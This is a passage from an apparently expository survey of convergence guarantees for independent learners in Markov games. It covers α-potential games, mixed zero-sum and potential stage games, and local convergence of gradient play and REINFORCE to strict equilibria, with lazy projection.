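Kalogiannis and Panageas extended this result to Markov games in 2023, provided that a single player controls the transitions at each state. The result requires players to interact in pairs and their payoffs to sum to zero, rather than requiring that there be only two players. The learners' independence depends on the method they use to find the coarse correlated equilibrium, and the polynomial-time decentralized method for Markov games requires shared random bits.

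### Nearly potential games and mixed stage games

Few games have an exact potential. In 2023 Xin Guo and colleagues introduced Markov α-potential games, in which the change in a player's value after a unilateral deviation differs from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. At a maximum of $\Phi$ no deviation raises $\Phi$, so no player can gain more than $\alpha$. Independent projected gradient steps still have a convergence guarantee, but it weakens as $\alpha$ grows.

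The bound can be weak, as in the employment game. The gains around its four cells add up to −5 instead of zero, so at least one of the four moves must have an error of 5/4 or more, and spreading the error evenly achieves $\alpha = 1.25$. The best potential has its maximum where the employee works and the employer inspects, but the employer could gain 1 there by trusting instead. Since payoffs in this game lie between 0 and 3, that cell is a poor approximation to an equilibrium.

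Sayin (2022) extended the convergence results in a different way, to games in which some states may be zero-sum and others potential games. The proof requires that only one player's action affects the transitions at each state. The value of the next state then adds to that player's payoff a term that depends only on the player's own action. In a zero-sum state, subtracting the same term from the opponent's payoff leaves the opponent's incentives unchanged, so the players still effectively face a zero-sum game. In a potential state, adding the term to $\Phi$ gives a potential for the new game. The players learn by a form of fictitious play over longer and longer finite games. They must observe one another's actions, so they are not independent learners in the strict sense.

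### Strict equilibria in any Markov game

Some convergence guarantees apply to any game, provided that the equilibrium is strict and the players start close to it. At a strict equilibrium, each player's action is better than their alternatives by some margin. Small changes in the other players' policies therefore do not change which action is best, and every player's gradient keeps pointing towards the equilibrium. In the coordination game, player 1 moves towards B whenever $q$ is below 1/3, whether $q$ is rising or falling.

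*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that gradient play with exact gradients reaches a strict equilibrium in finitely many steps if it starts close enough. When the coordination game's rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem covers only starts near (B,B) with $p$ and $q$ up to about 0.004, although every start with both below 1/3 leads to (B,B).

Giannou and colleagues prove a version for players who estimate their gradients with REINFORCE. Their first result covers a wider class of equilibria, those that satisfy a condition like the second-order condition for a maximum. If play starts near such an equilibrium and the learning rates are small enough, the current policies converge to it with any desired probability below 1. With learning rates of order $1/n$ in episode $n$ and exploration of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium falls as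 $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided play stays nearby.

Lazy projection makes convergence to deterministic equilibria, which are strict in almost all games, exact after finitely many episodes. Each player keeps a running total of its gradient steps and projects only when it needs a policy. Suppose a player has two actions and its total for A exceeds its total for B by 11. A noisy step that lowers this difference by 4 leaves it at 7, and the policy is still to choose A with certainty. Ordinary projection would have cut the difference to 1 after the previous step, so the same noise would bring it to −3 and switch the policy entirely to B. Only the policy before exploration is added converges exactly, and the exploration fades more gradually.

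The learners in these results are fully independent. They all follow the same rule, and none has to learn more slowly than the others. However, the guarantees require play to start near the target equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues explain that this restriction cannot be removed in general, because gradient play may be attracted to several equilibria or cycles, and because unlucky noise can always push play out of the region around the target. The results for strict equilibria also do not cover games that have none, such as matching pennies and the employment game.
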